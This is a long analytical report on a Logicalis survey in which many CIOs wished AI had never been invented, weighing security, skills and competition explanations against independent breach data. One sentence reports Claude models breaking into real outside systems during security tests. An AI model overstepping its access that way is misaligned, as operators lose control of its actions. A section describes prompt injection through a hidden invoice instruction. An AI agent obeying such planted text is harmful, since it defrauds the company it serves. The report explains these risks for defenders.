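The share of respondents reporting security incidents fell from 88% to 77% in a year when appetite for AI grew almost everywhere. If security fears explained the wish, that share might be expected to have risen. Logicalis left the fall out of its April release. If both samples had been random, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about three points.

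In October 2025, when the higher figure of 88% was still current, Logicalis cited it as a reason for expanding its range of security services, in an announcement listed on its news page (Logicalis, 2025).

The fall doesn't prove that companies became safer. Different people answered each year, and an "incident" could be anything from one infected laptop to a stolen customer database. According to Logicalis' *The CIO's mandate to unlock growth through technology* (2025), 43% of organisations had suffered more than one incident. The share of CIOs who wished AI had never been invented is the same only by coincidence. The text of the 2026 report gives no equivalent figure for repeat incidents, so the number of incidents per company could have risen even as fewer companies reported any.

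AI was already among the leading threats in the 2025 survey. AI-driven attacks stood at 34%, behind malware and ransomware at 42% and data breaches at 37%, but a point ahead of phishing at 33%. At face value, the figures show AI falling to 28% and dropping behind phishing in the later edition, which Logicalis publicised as showing AI's arrival beside the older threats.

That comparison is unreliable, however. "AI-driven attacks" are carried out by criminals who use AI, while "AI itself" could include an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. It is also unclear what the 2025 percentages measured, because Logicalis's press release called them top concerns but the 2025 report describes the 42% as malware's share of breaches. The two lists can't show whether CIOs had become more or less afraid of AI by the time they were asked if they wished it had never been invented.

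### How the explanation changed

In the March release printed by Sync NI, Logicalis tied the wish to the pace of adoption. Security findings appeared later in it, but Logicalis did not connect them with the wish. Bob Bailkoski said in the release that organisations were short of "frameworks, skills and confidence", and he didn't mention attacks.

The April release reports the wish after figures on breaches and ransom budgets, but the sentence about the wish gives no security reason for it. That sentence contrasts the wish with AI's benefits, stating that just under half of CIOs often wish AI had not been invented "Despite the opportunities presented by AI". Readers have to infer a security reason from the surrounding sentences. Williams did so, writing that the result underlined the pressure on teams facing persistent attacks with limited resources.

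Bailkoski also linked the wish to security risks in his trade magazine article. Logicalis put a version of it on its own site in June. The article and the April release both rely on the survey behind the March release, not on new interviews with the respondents. Bailkoski may have learned about their reasons from talking to customers, but he offers no such evidence in the article.

### What separate percentages can show

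In the survey, 57% of respondents said staff were endangering data security and 43% wished AI had never been invented. These figures don't show how many people gave both answers. Because the percentages add up to 100, the two groups could have no members in common. It is also possible that everyone who wished AI had never been invented was worried about staff. The overlap could therefore be anything from 0% to 43% of respondents.

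If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.25, or about 25% of respondents.

So even if Logicalis reported that a quarter of CIOs both worried about staff and wished AI had never been invented, that would not be evidence of a connection. The overlap would have to be clearly above 25% to suggest one.

The same arithmetic works for any other answer in the survey, including those that point to a cause other than security:

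| Answer | Share of respondents | Smallest possible overlap with the wish | Overlap if unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a significant risk | 28% | 0% | 12% | 28% |
| Staff endanger data security | 57% | 0% | 25% | 43% |
| Adoption is too fast | 51% | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| Lack of skills is a barrier | 88% | 31% | 38% | 43% |
| Respondent makes the final decision on AI | 59% | 2% | 25% | 43% |
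| No strong confidence in measurable value | 62% | 5% | 27% | 43% |
| Dependence on a single AI supplier | 59% | 2% | 25% | 43% |
| Worry about an AI bubble | 67% | 10% | 29% | 43% |

Lack of skills has the largest guaranteed overlap with the wish, but only because nearly everyone named it. The only limit relevant to security comes from the 28% who named AI as a significant risk. Even if all of them wished AI had never been invented, at least another 150 respondents (15%) shared the wish without naming AI as a risk. They make up more than a third of the 430 who had the wish. Some of them may have left AI off their list because they could choose only a few threats. This weakens the evidence, but it still counts against Bailkoski's reading of the wish as a statement about risk.

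### What a cross-tabulation would add

Vanson Bourne has each respondent's full set of answers, so it could easily measure the overlap with a cross-tabulation, a table showing how answers to one question vary with answers to another. Logicalis has not published one for this question.

Suppose the table showed that 306 of the 570 respondents who thought staff endangered data (54%) also wished AI had never been invented, compared with 124 of the other 430 (29%). That would look like strong evidence that fear of leaks causes the wish, and Logicalis could truthfully report that worried CIOs were almost twice as likely to have it.

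Acquiescence bias alone could produce exactly those numbers. Say 200 of 1,000 respondents agree with any statement put to them, and the other 800 see no connection between the two subjects. Of those 800, 370 think staff endanger data and 430 don't, and 29% of each group (106 and 124 people) wish AI had never been invented. The 200 who agree with everything also count as worried about data, so 306 of the 570 worried respondents (54%) wish AI had never been invented, compared with 29% of the rest, even though security influenced nobody's answer.

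Sincere answers could mislead in other ways. Understaffing may cause both a CIO's poor control over data and a general weariness with AI. Or a CIO who already disliked AI may look harder for its dangers. Asking CIOs for their reasons before mentioning any would give better evidence than a cross-tabulation. Surveying the same CIOs twice, a year apart, would be better still, because it could show whether those who suffered an AI-related breach in between had become more likely to wish AI had never been invented.

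### The British finding on data leaks

Logicalis later released a British result that seems to support the security explanation more strongly. Hill (2026), in *UK CIOs confront AI's rising risks and governance gaps*, reported on 3 June that 96% of UK CIOs worried about sensitive information leaking through flaws in AI. Hill called the source a recent study but did not describe its method.

The figures were published by 14 May and don't appear to come from a new study. IT Brief UK's *UK CIOs warn AI adoption outpaces governance readiness* (2026) attributes them to Logicalis's annual survey of 1,000 people, without giving the number of British respondents. The 96% therefore almost certainly comes from the same respondents as the British 38%, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure.

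Worry about leaks can't explain why some British respondents wished AI had never been invented and others didn't, because nearly all of them had that worry. With 96% worried about leaks and 38% wishing AI had never been invented, at least 58% were worried but did not have the wish. At least 94% of those without the wish were worried, as were at least 89% of those with it.

CIOs who wished AI had never been invented might differ from the others in how much they worried, but Logicalis reported only that respondents were "concerned", which could mean anything from mild unease to serious worry. Almost as many were concerned about losing customers' trust through AI mistakes or ethical breaches (95%) and about damage to their reputation and legal consequences (94%). Since about 95% reported each of these three concerns, respondents probably said yes to most of the list. Few executives would tell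 an interviewer that they were not at all concerned about a leak of confidential information.

### Speed, skills and other explanations

Comparing countries is a rough way to test the alternative explanations. If something made CIOs wish AI had never been invented, it should be more common in countries where the wish is more common. Logicalis has released enough national results to try this for Britain and Australia, although the Australian figure for the wish comes from a single remark by Lisa Fortey.

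| Answer | UK | Australia | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wished AI had never been invented | 38% | over 50% (unconfirmed) | 43% |
| Adoption is too fast | 36% | 32% | 51% |
| Lack of skills is a barrier | 81% | 93% | 88% |
| AI strategy not fully aligned with business plan | 61% | 66% | 54% |
| No strong confidence in measurable value | 66% | 84% | 62% |
| Worry about an AI bubble or the AI market | about 50% | 64% | 67% |
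| Growing dependence on one AI supplier | no figure | 52% | 59% |
| Respondent makes the final decision on AI | no figure | 47% | 59% |
| Staff endanger data security | no figure | 64% | 57% |
| Slower response to incidents | no figure | 34% | 41% |

The British figures on value and on a bubble include Ireland, and the value figure is given in the stronger wording from Logicalis's British and Irish page.

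The British results, unlike the Australian ones, are consistent with speed being the reason for the wish, since fewer British CIOs thought adoption was too fast and fewer wished AI had never been invented. Australia is also unusual for its region. On Logicalis's Asia-Pacific page, regional chief executive Lee Chong-Win writes that more than half of CIOs there felt adoption was moving too quickly, against 32% in Australia. Lagonsin then covers security, suppliers and environmental impact without giving an Australian percentage for the wish. If Fortey misspoke, the Australian results are not evidence for or against any of the explanations.

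Security explains the wish no better than speed does when Australia is compared with elsewhere. A larger share of Australian CIOs thought staff were putting data at risk, but a smaller share reported slower responses to incidents. Similar shares of organisations had suffered an incident (75% in Australia, 77% elsewhere), and just over a quarter in both groups named AI as a significant risk. Only 20% of Australian CIOs were extremely confident that they could see all the AI tools in use, which is a weakness in both security and management.

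Lack of skills is the only explanation in the table that rises in step with the wish, from Britain to the worldwide figure to Australia. It would make sense as a cause, because a CIO whose team doesn't understand AI has to answer for a system that nobody in the department can repair. Only 44% of respondents said they fully grasped the risks of adopting it, according to the March release. But three points are very few. An answer with no connection to the wish would still have one chance in six of falling into the same order, and the table has five answers with figures for all three places. The chance that at least one of five unrelated answers would line up is roughly

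1 − (5/6)^5 ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

Disappointment with returns fits the results in Australia but not in Britain, where doubts about returns were slightly more common than worldwide but the wish was less common. In the 2025 report, 86% of CIOs said they faced growing pressure to prove a return on AI, while 64% said their investments in new technology generally had yet to deliver one. A CIO who has to defend spending to a board every few months without evidence that it worked might therefore wish AI had never been invented.

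Responsibility is harder to test as a reason for the wish. In the Brazilian edition, Logicalis argues that many departments own AI systems while the CIO increasingly answers for the consequences. The closest published figure is the 59% of CIOs who make the final decision on implementing AI, but those CIOs can also refuse it. A CIO who gets blamed for AI that somebody else approved may be more frustrated. Australia, where only 47% had the final say, would fit that explanation. Logicalis has not published how many CIOs expect to take the blame.

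Dependence on a single supplier and fear of an AI bubble look like weaker explanations for the wish. Fewer Australians than average reported either one. The Irish release described the 59% as believing they were "too reliant" on one supplier, but in the Brazilian edition they only recognise that they are increasingly dependent on one, which need not be a complaint. A CIO worried about dependence might wish for more suppliers, and one who feared a bubble might wish for less spending, but neither worry leads naturally to wishing AI had never been invented.

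These explanations also overlap. If an employee pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot, the CIO has a security problem, but the cause may be that nobody trained the employee or that the company adopted AI before writing any rules. The 62% who compromised on governance did so because they lacked knowledge or capability, so their answer is evidence about skills as well as governance, and Logicalis puts it in the report's security chapter. A CIO with all of these problems might not be able to say which one prompted the wish.

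## How does AI add to companies' security risks, and what do independent records show?

AI adds to a company's security risks in four main ways. Staff paste confidential data into unapproved tools. Hidden instructions in a document or web page mislead an AI agent. Agents have more access than their tasks require. Attackers use AI to write phishing messages and find flaws in software.

Independent records support the worries that staff are exposing company data through AI tools and that companies repair software flaws too slowly. They show no sign that breaches became more common as AI spread in 2025. It is unclear how often hidden instructions succeed and whether AI has slowed the response to incidents.

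### How the 77% compares with other breach rates

In Logicalis's survey, 77% of respondents reported a security incident in the past year. The best official comparison is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office. Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses, mostly by telephone, between August and December 2025, and 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. The rate was 42% among businesses with fewer than ten employees, 65% among those with 50 to 249, and 69% among those with 250 or more.

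Only the 69% is comparable with Logicalis's 77%, because Logicalis surveyed only organisations of that size. The 69% comes from 155 businesses, so its margin of error is about seven points and the true figure could be as high as 76%. Logicalis's figure is barely above that, and it covers many countries.

How well the two figures agree depends on what counts as an incident. DSIT and the Home Office include failed attempts. Among large businesses, 63% reported phishing, but only 23% reported malware aimed at their devices and 7% reported ransomware, while 48% had experienced a cyber crime as defined by Home Office rules. Logicalis's 77% fits the official figure if its respondents counted fraudulent emails that nobody acted on, but is far too high if they counted only successful break-ins.

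According to DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, other surveys can be less representative of British organisations because they cover only larger employers, spread their interviews over several countries, or collect answers only online. Logicalis's survey has at least the first two of these limitations.

Two well-known industry studies can't provide a breach rate. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), usually called the DBIR, uses case files from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others. It covers more than 31,000 cases, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). But nobody knows how many companies had no incident to report. For its annual study of breach costs, IBM (2026) commissioned the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to study 602 organisations,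 all of which had suffered a breach.

| Source | Coverage | What counts | Period | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logicalis | 1,000 respondents worldwide, at organisations with over 250 staff | "Security incident", undefined | Year before interviews in late 2025 | 77% |
| DSIT and the Home Office | Random sample of UK businesses | Any breach or attack noticed, including failed attempts | Year before interviews in August to December 2025 | 43% overall, 69% of large businesses |
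| Verizon | Case files from many contributors | Incidents that harm data or systems; breaches only if an outsider obtained data | November 2024 to October 2025 | Not measurable |
| IBM | 602 breached organisations | Data breaches | March 2025 to February 2026 | 100% by design |

Verizon and IBM both sell security services, so they have the same kind of commercial interest as Logicalis. IBM's study also relies on reports from the breached organisations, although these cover actual events rather than general worries.

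The British trend gives little support to the idea that AI made 2025 a worse year for security. The overall rate was 43% in each of the last two surveys, down from 50% in the one before. Ransomware fell from 3% of businesses to 1%. Logicalis's figure for incidents also fell. Both the British and Logicalis surveys would miss a leak that nobody noticed.

Most of the attacks in the British survey did little damage. At least half of the affected businesses said their most disruptive attack cost them nothing, and the median cost for medium and large businesses was £30. IBM's average was $4.99 million. The figures differ so much because IBM studied only organisations that had lost data, while the British survey counts even a phishing email that was deleted. CIOs have reason to fear the rare expensive case, but it is a poor guide to losses in an ordinary year.

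### From a pasted contract to a missing log entry

Suppose a purchasing manager has to summarise a long supplier contract before a meeting. Her company has not approved an AI tool, so she opens a free chatbot on her work laptop, logs in with her personal account and pastes in the contract. She gets a good summary and thinks no more about it.

The text has left the company over an encrypted connection, and the network records show only an ordinary visit to a popular website. The chatbot's provider stores the conversation under terms that the manager accepted, so the company cannot set a deletion date or check who has access. The company's document system records that she opened the contract, which is part of her job, but not that she copied the text or where she pasted it.

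Three months later, a criminal gets into her chatbot account with a password she had used elsewhere, and the supplier complains that its confidential prices are circulating. The security team finds nothing unusual in the records it has, which cover email, file transfers and logins to the document system. The team may spend days looking for an intruder who was never in the company's systems.

Eventually somebody asks the purchasing staff. The manager may have forgotten the summary or be afraid to mention it. Only she can open the chat history, and she may have deleted it. If the contract included personal data, British and European law usually gives the company 72 hours to report the breach after discovering it.

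With a company account on an approved tool, the team could have searched a log of who had entered what, and when. That missing log is the "blind spot" in the Logicalis survey. Without it, shadow AI could slow the response to an incident even when the AI itself made no mistakes.

Verizon analysed records from data loss prevention software, which flags or blocks confidential material leaving a company. It found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users had gone through accounts that did not belong to their employer. Shadow AI had become the third most common type of risky action by well-meaning staff, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Staff submitted source code most often, and research or technical documents appeared in 3.2% of violations.

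These figures come from software on people's computers, so they are better evidence of what staff are doing than an executive's guess. They support the 57% of Logicalis respondents who thought employees were endangering data. But they don't show how often an outsider obtained any of the data, and they cover only companies that run this software.

Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes the 45% as the share of employees using unapproved AI, but the report's executive summary makes clear that the figure also includes approved tools.

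AI browser extensions are a less visible form of shadow AI. They may be able to read the pages a person opens, including internal ones, even if the person never pastes anything into an AI tool. At the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera.pages.dev, 2026), a security practitioner's account of the full report.

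IBM comes closer to measuring harm. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents in IBM's latest study. The figure was 20% the year before, according to Callahan (2026) in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*. But an incident can involve an AI tool that didn't cause it. If regular use of AI tripled in a year, as in Verizon's data, unapproved tools would appear in many more investigations even if they were harmless.

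The British survey, which asked about AI for the first time, found that 45% of large businesses had adopted AI tools. That seems low next to the near-universal appetite for AI in the Logicalis survey, but respondents may not know what staff use privately, so actual use is probably higher. Among businesses of all sizes that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no such plans. These answers support the worry about weak AI governance.

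It is harder to test whether AI has slowed incident response. In the Logicalis survey, 41% of respondents reported slower response, which is plausible. DSIT and the Home Office report that 76% of large businesses have a formal response plan, but not how quickly they act on it, so these records neither confirm nor contradict the survey finding.

### Hidden instructions and agents with too much access

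A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it should only process. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in that material, a technique called prompt injection.

If a company uses an AI agent to read invoices and update payment records, an attacker could send an invoice containing an instruction to AI systems to change the supplier's bank details, in lettering too faint for a person to notice. The agent may treat the instruction as part of its task and make the change. The attacker wouldn't have to break into the company's systems, because the invoice would arrive through the usual inbox.

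The damage depends on what the agent can do. If it can only propose changes for a clerk to approve, the clerk will probably stop the fraud. If it can edit supplier accounts and release payments, the money may be gone before anyone checks. Security teams therefore try to give people and programs only the access their tasks require.

Companies often give agents more access than they need because it saves time. Connecting an agent through an administrator's account takes minutes, while listing every file and action it needs may take weeks. The project then changes or ends, and nobody removes the access. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns that the accounts agents use often have elevated privileges and are hard to inventory. Fewer than half of the organisations IBM studied were actively securing such non-human accounts.

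Excess access is dangerous even without prompt injection, because a thief can use it directly. In 2025, attackers stole digital keys belonging to Drift, Salesloft's sales chat application. They used the keys to copy customer data from Salesforce, the sales database connected to Drift, and the victims included Google, Cisco and Zscaler, according to jcmunera.pages.dev.

An AI agent can also overstep without an attacker. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

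IBM's figures support the worry about access. More than 20% of the organisations it studied, or at least 120 of the 602, reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications. Of those, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. In the whole sample, 40% had such controls. Taking the attacked group as 20%, the share with controls among all the others would be

(0.40 − 0.20 × 0.08) / 0.80 = 0.48, or 48%.

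So about 52% of the other organisations lacked controls, compared with 92% of those attacked through AI. But the two percentages may come from differently worded questions, and an organisation that has just been attacked is likely to judge its controls more harshly.

The most common causes of these AI breaches were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). Both problems were familiar to CIOs long before chatbots. Criminals also attack flaws in the software that companies use to build and run AI. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products. VulnCheck saw attackers use ten of them against decoy systems it had set up. In some cases the intruders looked for keys to paid AI services.

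Much less is known about prompt injection. The mechanism is real, but there is no sound figure for how often it harms companies. IBM puts the average cost of a prompt-injection incident at $5.89 million, but neither its press release nor its article gives the number of cases behind the average, which could be very small. The British survey does not list prompt injection as a type of attack. Companies could also record an incident in which an AI agent was misled as ordinary payment fraud or a data leak.

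### Phishing and software flaws

Many phishing emails used to be easy to spot because of bad spelling or odd phrasing. A language model can write a fluent message in almost any language and adapt it to the recipient's job. Some people interviewed for the British survey believed phishing had become easier to carry out and worried that staff would no longer spot the fakes. Most had no direct knowledge of AI in the attacks they received but assumed that criminals were using it.

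So far, the totals don't show a surge in phishing. It reached 38% of British businesses, down from 42% two years earlier. Verizon found that 16% of breaches began with phishing, the same share as the year before. AI may still have made individual messages more convincing without changing these totals, since better filters could have hidden the effect and companies usually can't tell who or what wrote a message. *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reported that some security specialists doubt whether the British government's approach matches the scale of AI-driven threats.

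IBM reported that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches. That share was 56% higher than the year before, which implies an earlier share of about 16%. Most of these cases involved faked voices or images of real people, or malware made with AI. The victims had to judge whether the attacker had used AI, and they may have become more likely to suspect it.

AI companies can see some malicious use of their models directly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity over the year to March 2026. About 69% had sought help building attack tools, mainly malware. From the first half of the year to the second, phishing-related requests fell by 8.6%, while the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The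 sample includes only Claude users who were caught and left enough evidence to classify.

Verizon worked with Anthropic on a similar set of accounts and found little new in the attacks. The typical AI-assisted technique already appeared in 55 known examples of malware, and fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved rare techniques. Criminals mostly used AI to do familiar things faster, which still matters to an understaffed security team.

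AI makes a bigger difference to finding software flaws. It can read large amounts of code and identify mistakes that would let an intruder in. It can also compare a program before and after an update to work out which flaw the update fixed, so an attacker can target companies that haven't installed it.

In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, up from 20% the year before, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time. The 31% is a share of all breaches, whether or not they involved AI, and Verizon did not measure how many of them began with a flaw that AI had found. Verizon's press release introduced the figure as a finding about breaches "in an AI world", and Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* then described all of these breaches as AI-related.

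The same report gives another reason for the increase: slow repair of security flaws, which leaves companies open to attack whether or not criminals use AI. Companies fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38%. The median time to complete a repair rose from 32 days to 43, while the typical company had 50% more of these flaws to repair.

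### What changed after the interviews

Neither Verizon's cases nor Logicalis's interviews reflect the stronger models of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model used in Project Glasswing. According to Guru and colleagues, it could find and exploit software flaws nearly as well as the most skilled human researchers.

The number of recorded flaws then rose steeply. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. (CVE is the public catalogue of software flaws.) A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Changes in how organisations report flaws also contributed, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

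VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. In the first half of the year it found 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Attackers exploited flaws found by AI at about the same rate as others. Garrity traced 1,061 of these flaws and found that 14, or 1.3%, had been exploited.

The number of exploited flaws can grow even if the percentage exploited stays the same. If the 1.4% rate holds for all 100,222 flaws, about 1,400 would be exploited, and that number would rise as researchers found more flaws. Google's narrower count also rose. Greig reported in *Google* (2026) that the company found 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google attributed the increase mainly to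 faster attacks on flaws that already had fixes available.

Attackers have also become quicker, though less uniformly than some publicity suggests. Verizon said in its release that AI was cutting the time before an attack "from months to mere hours". VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Some attacks do come within hours, but the share of flaws on VulnCheck's list that attackers had exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%.

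For a CIO, the main change is a much longer list of possible repairs. The worry about software flaws therefore has better support now than when Vanson Bourne interviewed the CIOs. Installing every update at once could interrupt the business, and most of the flaws will never lead to an attack. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises companies to prioritize repairs by which flaws attackers are using, which systems they can reach and how much harm a failure would do.

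### AI on the defending side

The same abilities also help defenders. Security software can use AI to sort through alerts, recognise unusual behaviour and isolate an infected computer before a person has read the warning. Developers can use it to find flaws and draft fixes before they release a program.

Organisations that used AI and automation in their security work had breach costs $1.93 million lower on average, according to IBM, which sells such products. AI may not account for the full difference, because companies that can afford these tools may also have more staff and better backups. Still, the result suggests that AI can also help with security.

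Project Glasswing is a test of how much finding flaws helps when people still have to fix them. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings in May. By the middle of the year, Garrity could link only 126 of them to published flaws, and he concluded that the claims for AI-assisted discovery went beyond the evidence. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 published flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Publication lags behind discovery, partly because researchers normally give developers time to prepare a fix before revealing a flaw.

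The backlog is still large. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, cited VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of all these flaws had a confirmed fix.

Maintainers, some of them volunteers, have to check that each reported flaw is genuine, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links the overload of reports to the closure of programmes that accepted them, including one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

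A software fix protects a company only after the company installs it. Many companies install updates slowly, so each published fix also gives attackers a clue to a weakness that those companies still have. About half of the breached organisations in IBM's study used AI agents to detect or contain attacks, but only 18% used them to manage known flaws.

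## Why would CIOs wish AI away and still expand its use?

CIOs can wish AI had never been invented and still expand its use. They are wishing for a world in which nobody has AI, but they have to decide whether their companies should use it when rivals, suppliers and staff already have it.

In the 2026 survey, 94% of respondents said their organisation's appetite for AI had grown, 72% expected their organisation to spend more on generative AI within a year, and 60% expected it to invest in agents in that time. Yet 51% thought adoption was moving too fast, and 43% often wished AI had never been invented.

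The answers on appetite and spending describe the organisation, while the 43% figure describes how the CIOs themselves felt. In an August release, Logicalis (2026) reported that 60% of CIOs "confirm their organisations are planning investment in agentic AI". A CIO can report the board's plan without personally supporting it.

At least 370 of the roughly 430 CIOs who wished AI had never been invented worked for an organisation with a growing appetite for it. The overlap with planned spending is less certain. The figures guarantee only that 15% of all respondents both had the wish and worked for an organisation planning to spend on generative AI. For agents, that minimum is 3%, so most of those who wished AI away could have worked for organisations with no plans to buy agents, though this is unlikely.

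Competition between companies could explain why CIOs would wish AI away and still expand its use. Other people may also benefit from AI while the CIO is accountable for it, or CIOs may simply have mixed feelings.

### Competition

A company may adopt AI to avoid losing business to rivals that have it. Suppose two firms compete, and the numbers below measure how well each does.

| | Firm B adopts AI | Firm B does not |
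|---|---|---|
| Firm A adopts AI | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 1 |
| Firm A does not | A gets 1, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B adopts AI, A gets 2 by adopting it too and 1 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. Adopting is better for A either way, and likewise for B. So both adopt and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A's CIO could, without contradiction, recommend buying AI and sincerely wish it had never been invented. An agreement to hold back would be fragile, because either firm could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking it.

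The argument holds only if AI gives a firm an advantage over a rival without it, the advantage largely disappears once the rival has it too, and AI has costs that remain.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar problem for any number of firms. In the simplest version, automating a task saves a firm *s* but reduces demand by a larger amount *ℓ*, a loss that all *N* firms share equally. A firm that automates *L* tasks therefore gains *L*(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*). With ten firms, 100 tasks each, a saving of 0.6 per task and a loss of 1, each firm gains 100 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 50 by automating, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each ends up 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40 worse off than if none had. The incentive to automate grows with the number of firms, because each bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. However, a CIO would hardly notice an economy-wide fall in demand, so this loss probably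 didn't prompt many of the wishes in the survey.

The survey gives some support to the idea that companies fear being left behind. Of the respondents, 53% expected generative AI and agents to disrupt existing business models within two years. Companies have also kept investing despite poor returns. *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (Kelly, 2026) reports research by the advisory firm Gartner in which only 3% of organisations had achieved the savings they wanted through productivity gains. *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns* (Gibson, 2026) reports another Gartner survey, in which 44% of chief executives struggled to demonstrate financial returns from AI but were not cutting back on technology.

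Companies may keep expanding their use of AI because they fear falling behind rivals, but they may also be optimistic about it. The consulting firm BCG found early in 2026 that four in five chief executives were more hopeful about AI's returns than a year before.

Purchases alone don't show whether firms are better off than they would be in a world without AI. If each firm in the table instead got 3.5 when both adopt AI, adopting would still be the better choice whatever the rival did, so both would still adopt. But each would now be better off than in a world without AI, and neither would have reason to wish it away.

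### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

The closest experiment looked at social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) recruited American college students in the summer of 2023 to measure how much they valued TikTok and Instagram. They measured how much a student would need to be paid to give up the platform for four weeks while others stayed on it, and how much the same student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to give it up together.

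To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would draw a random payment. A student who had asked for less than that amount could receive it in return for leaving, while one who had asked for more would not get the offer. Students who exaggerated therefore risked missing a payment they would have been happy to accept. For the joint departure, one randomly chosen student would decide for everybody, and the researchers would pay each of the others just enough to compensate them for leaving.

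| Answers from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to leave if others were also offered money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

This has been called a product market trap. People in one are better off using the product than being left out while others use it, but they would be better off still if nobody used it. In the table of two firms, adopting AI is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to a firm whose rival has it, but AI's existence is worth 2 − 3 = −1. For the average TikTok user, the corresponding values were $55 and −$24. The $79 difference is a rough estimate of how much worse it would be to be the only student without TikTok than to attend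 a university where nobody used it.

The Instagram result is weaker than the average suggests. The median user would have needed about $10 to accept everyone leaving, so a minority with strong feelings pulled the average below zero.

Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and most participants were women. Four weeks is a short time, and students also have friends outside their university. The joint departure never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching that number at 45% on average, so they had some reason to take the question seriously. The authors acknowledge that their description of the plan came close to deception.

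Unlike these students, who spend their own money and decide alone, a CIO spends a company's money and shares the decision. The reasons for use also differ. Among users who would have preferred a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed for fear of missing out, and fewer than one in ten mentioned productivity or convenience. A company can use AI to forecast sales even if no competitor does. In that respect AI resembles the navigation apps that Bursztyn and colleagues tested for comparison. Students valued those apps even after the researchers took everyone's use into account, and only 5% preferred a world without them.

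In a later experiment, some of the same researchers asked 993 American parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*). The amount rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Yet 44% of parents would have preferred that no students be allowed to use AI. That share was 57% among parents who had read about a study in which unrestricted AI use harmed students' mathematics, but these parents offered no less for the subscription.

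In follow-up tests, hearing that more teenagers used AI did little to change parents' opinion of its quality. Parents are therefore more likely to follow others because they feel pressure to keep up than because they take wide use as a sign of quality, which would not be a trap. Companies may feel similar pressure, but they can also see whether a rival's AI project makes money, and would learn more from that than a parent learns from the percentage of teenagers using AI.

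How well a company can manage without AI also depends on what its rivals do. Customers may accept a reply in two days if no competitor answers sooner. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect among social media users, who valued other apps much more when everybody had to leave TikTok than when only they had to leave.

This limits what ordinary measures of AI's value can show. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that American adults surveyed in March 2026 would have needed an average of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, though the median was $11.40. Those sums measure what access is worth to people while others keep theirs, so they don't show whether the same adults are glad that chatbots exist.

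### Benefits for one department, blame for another

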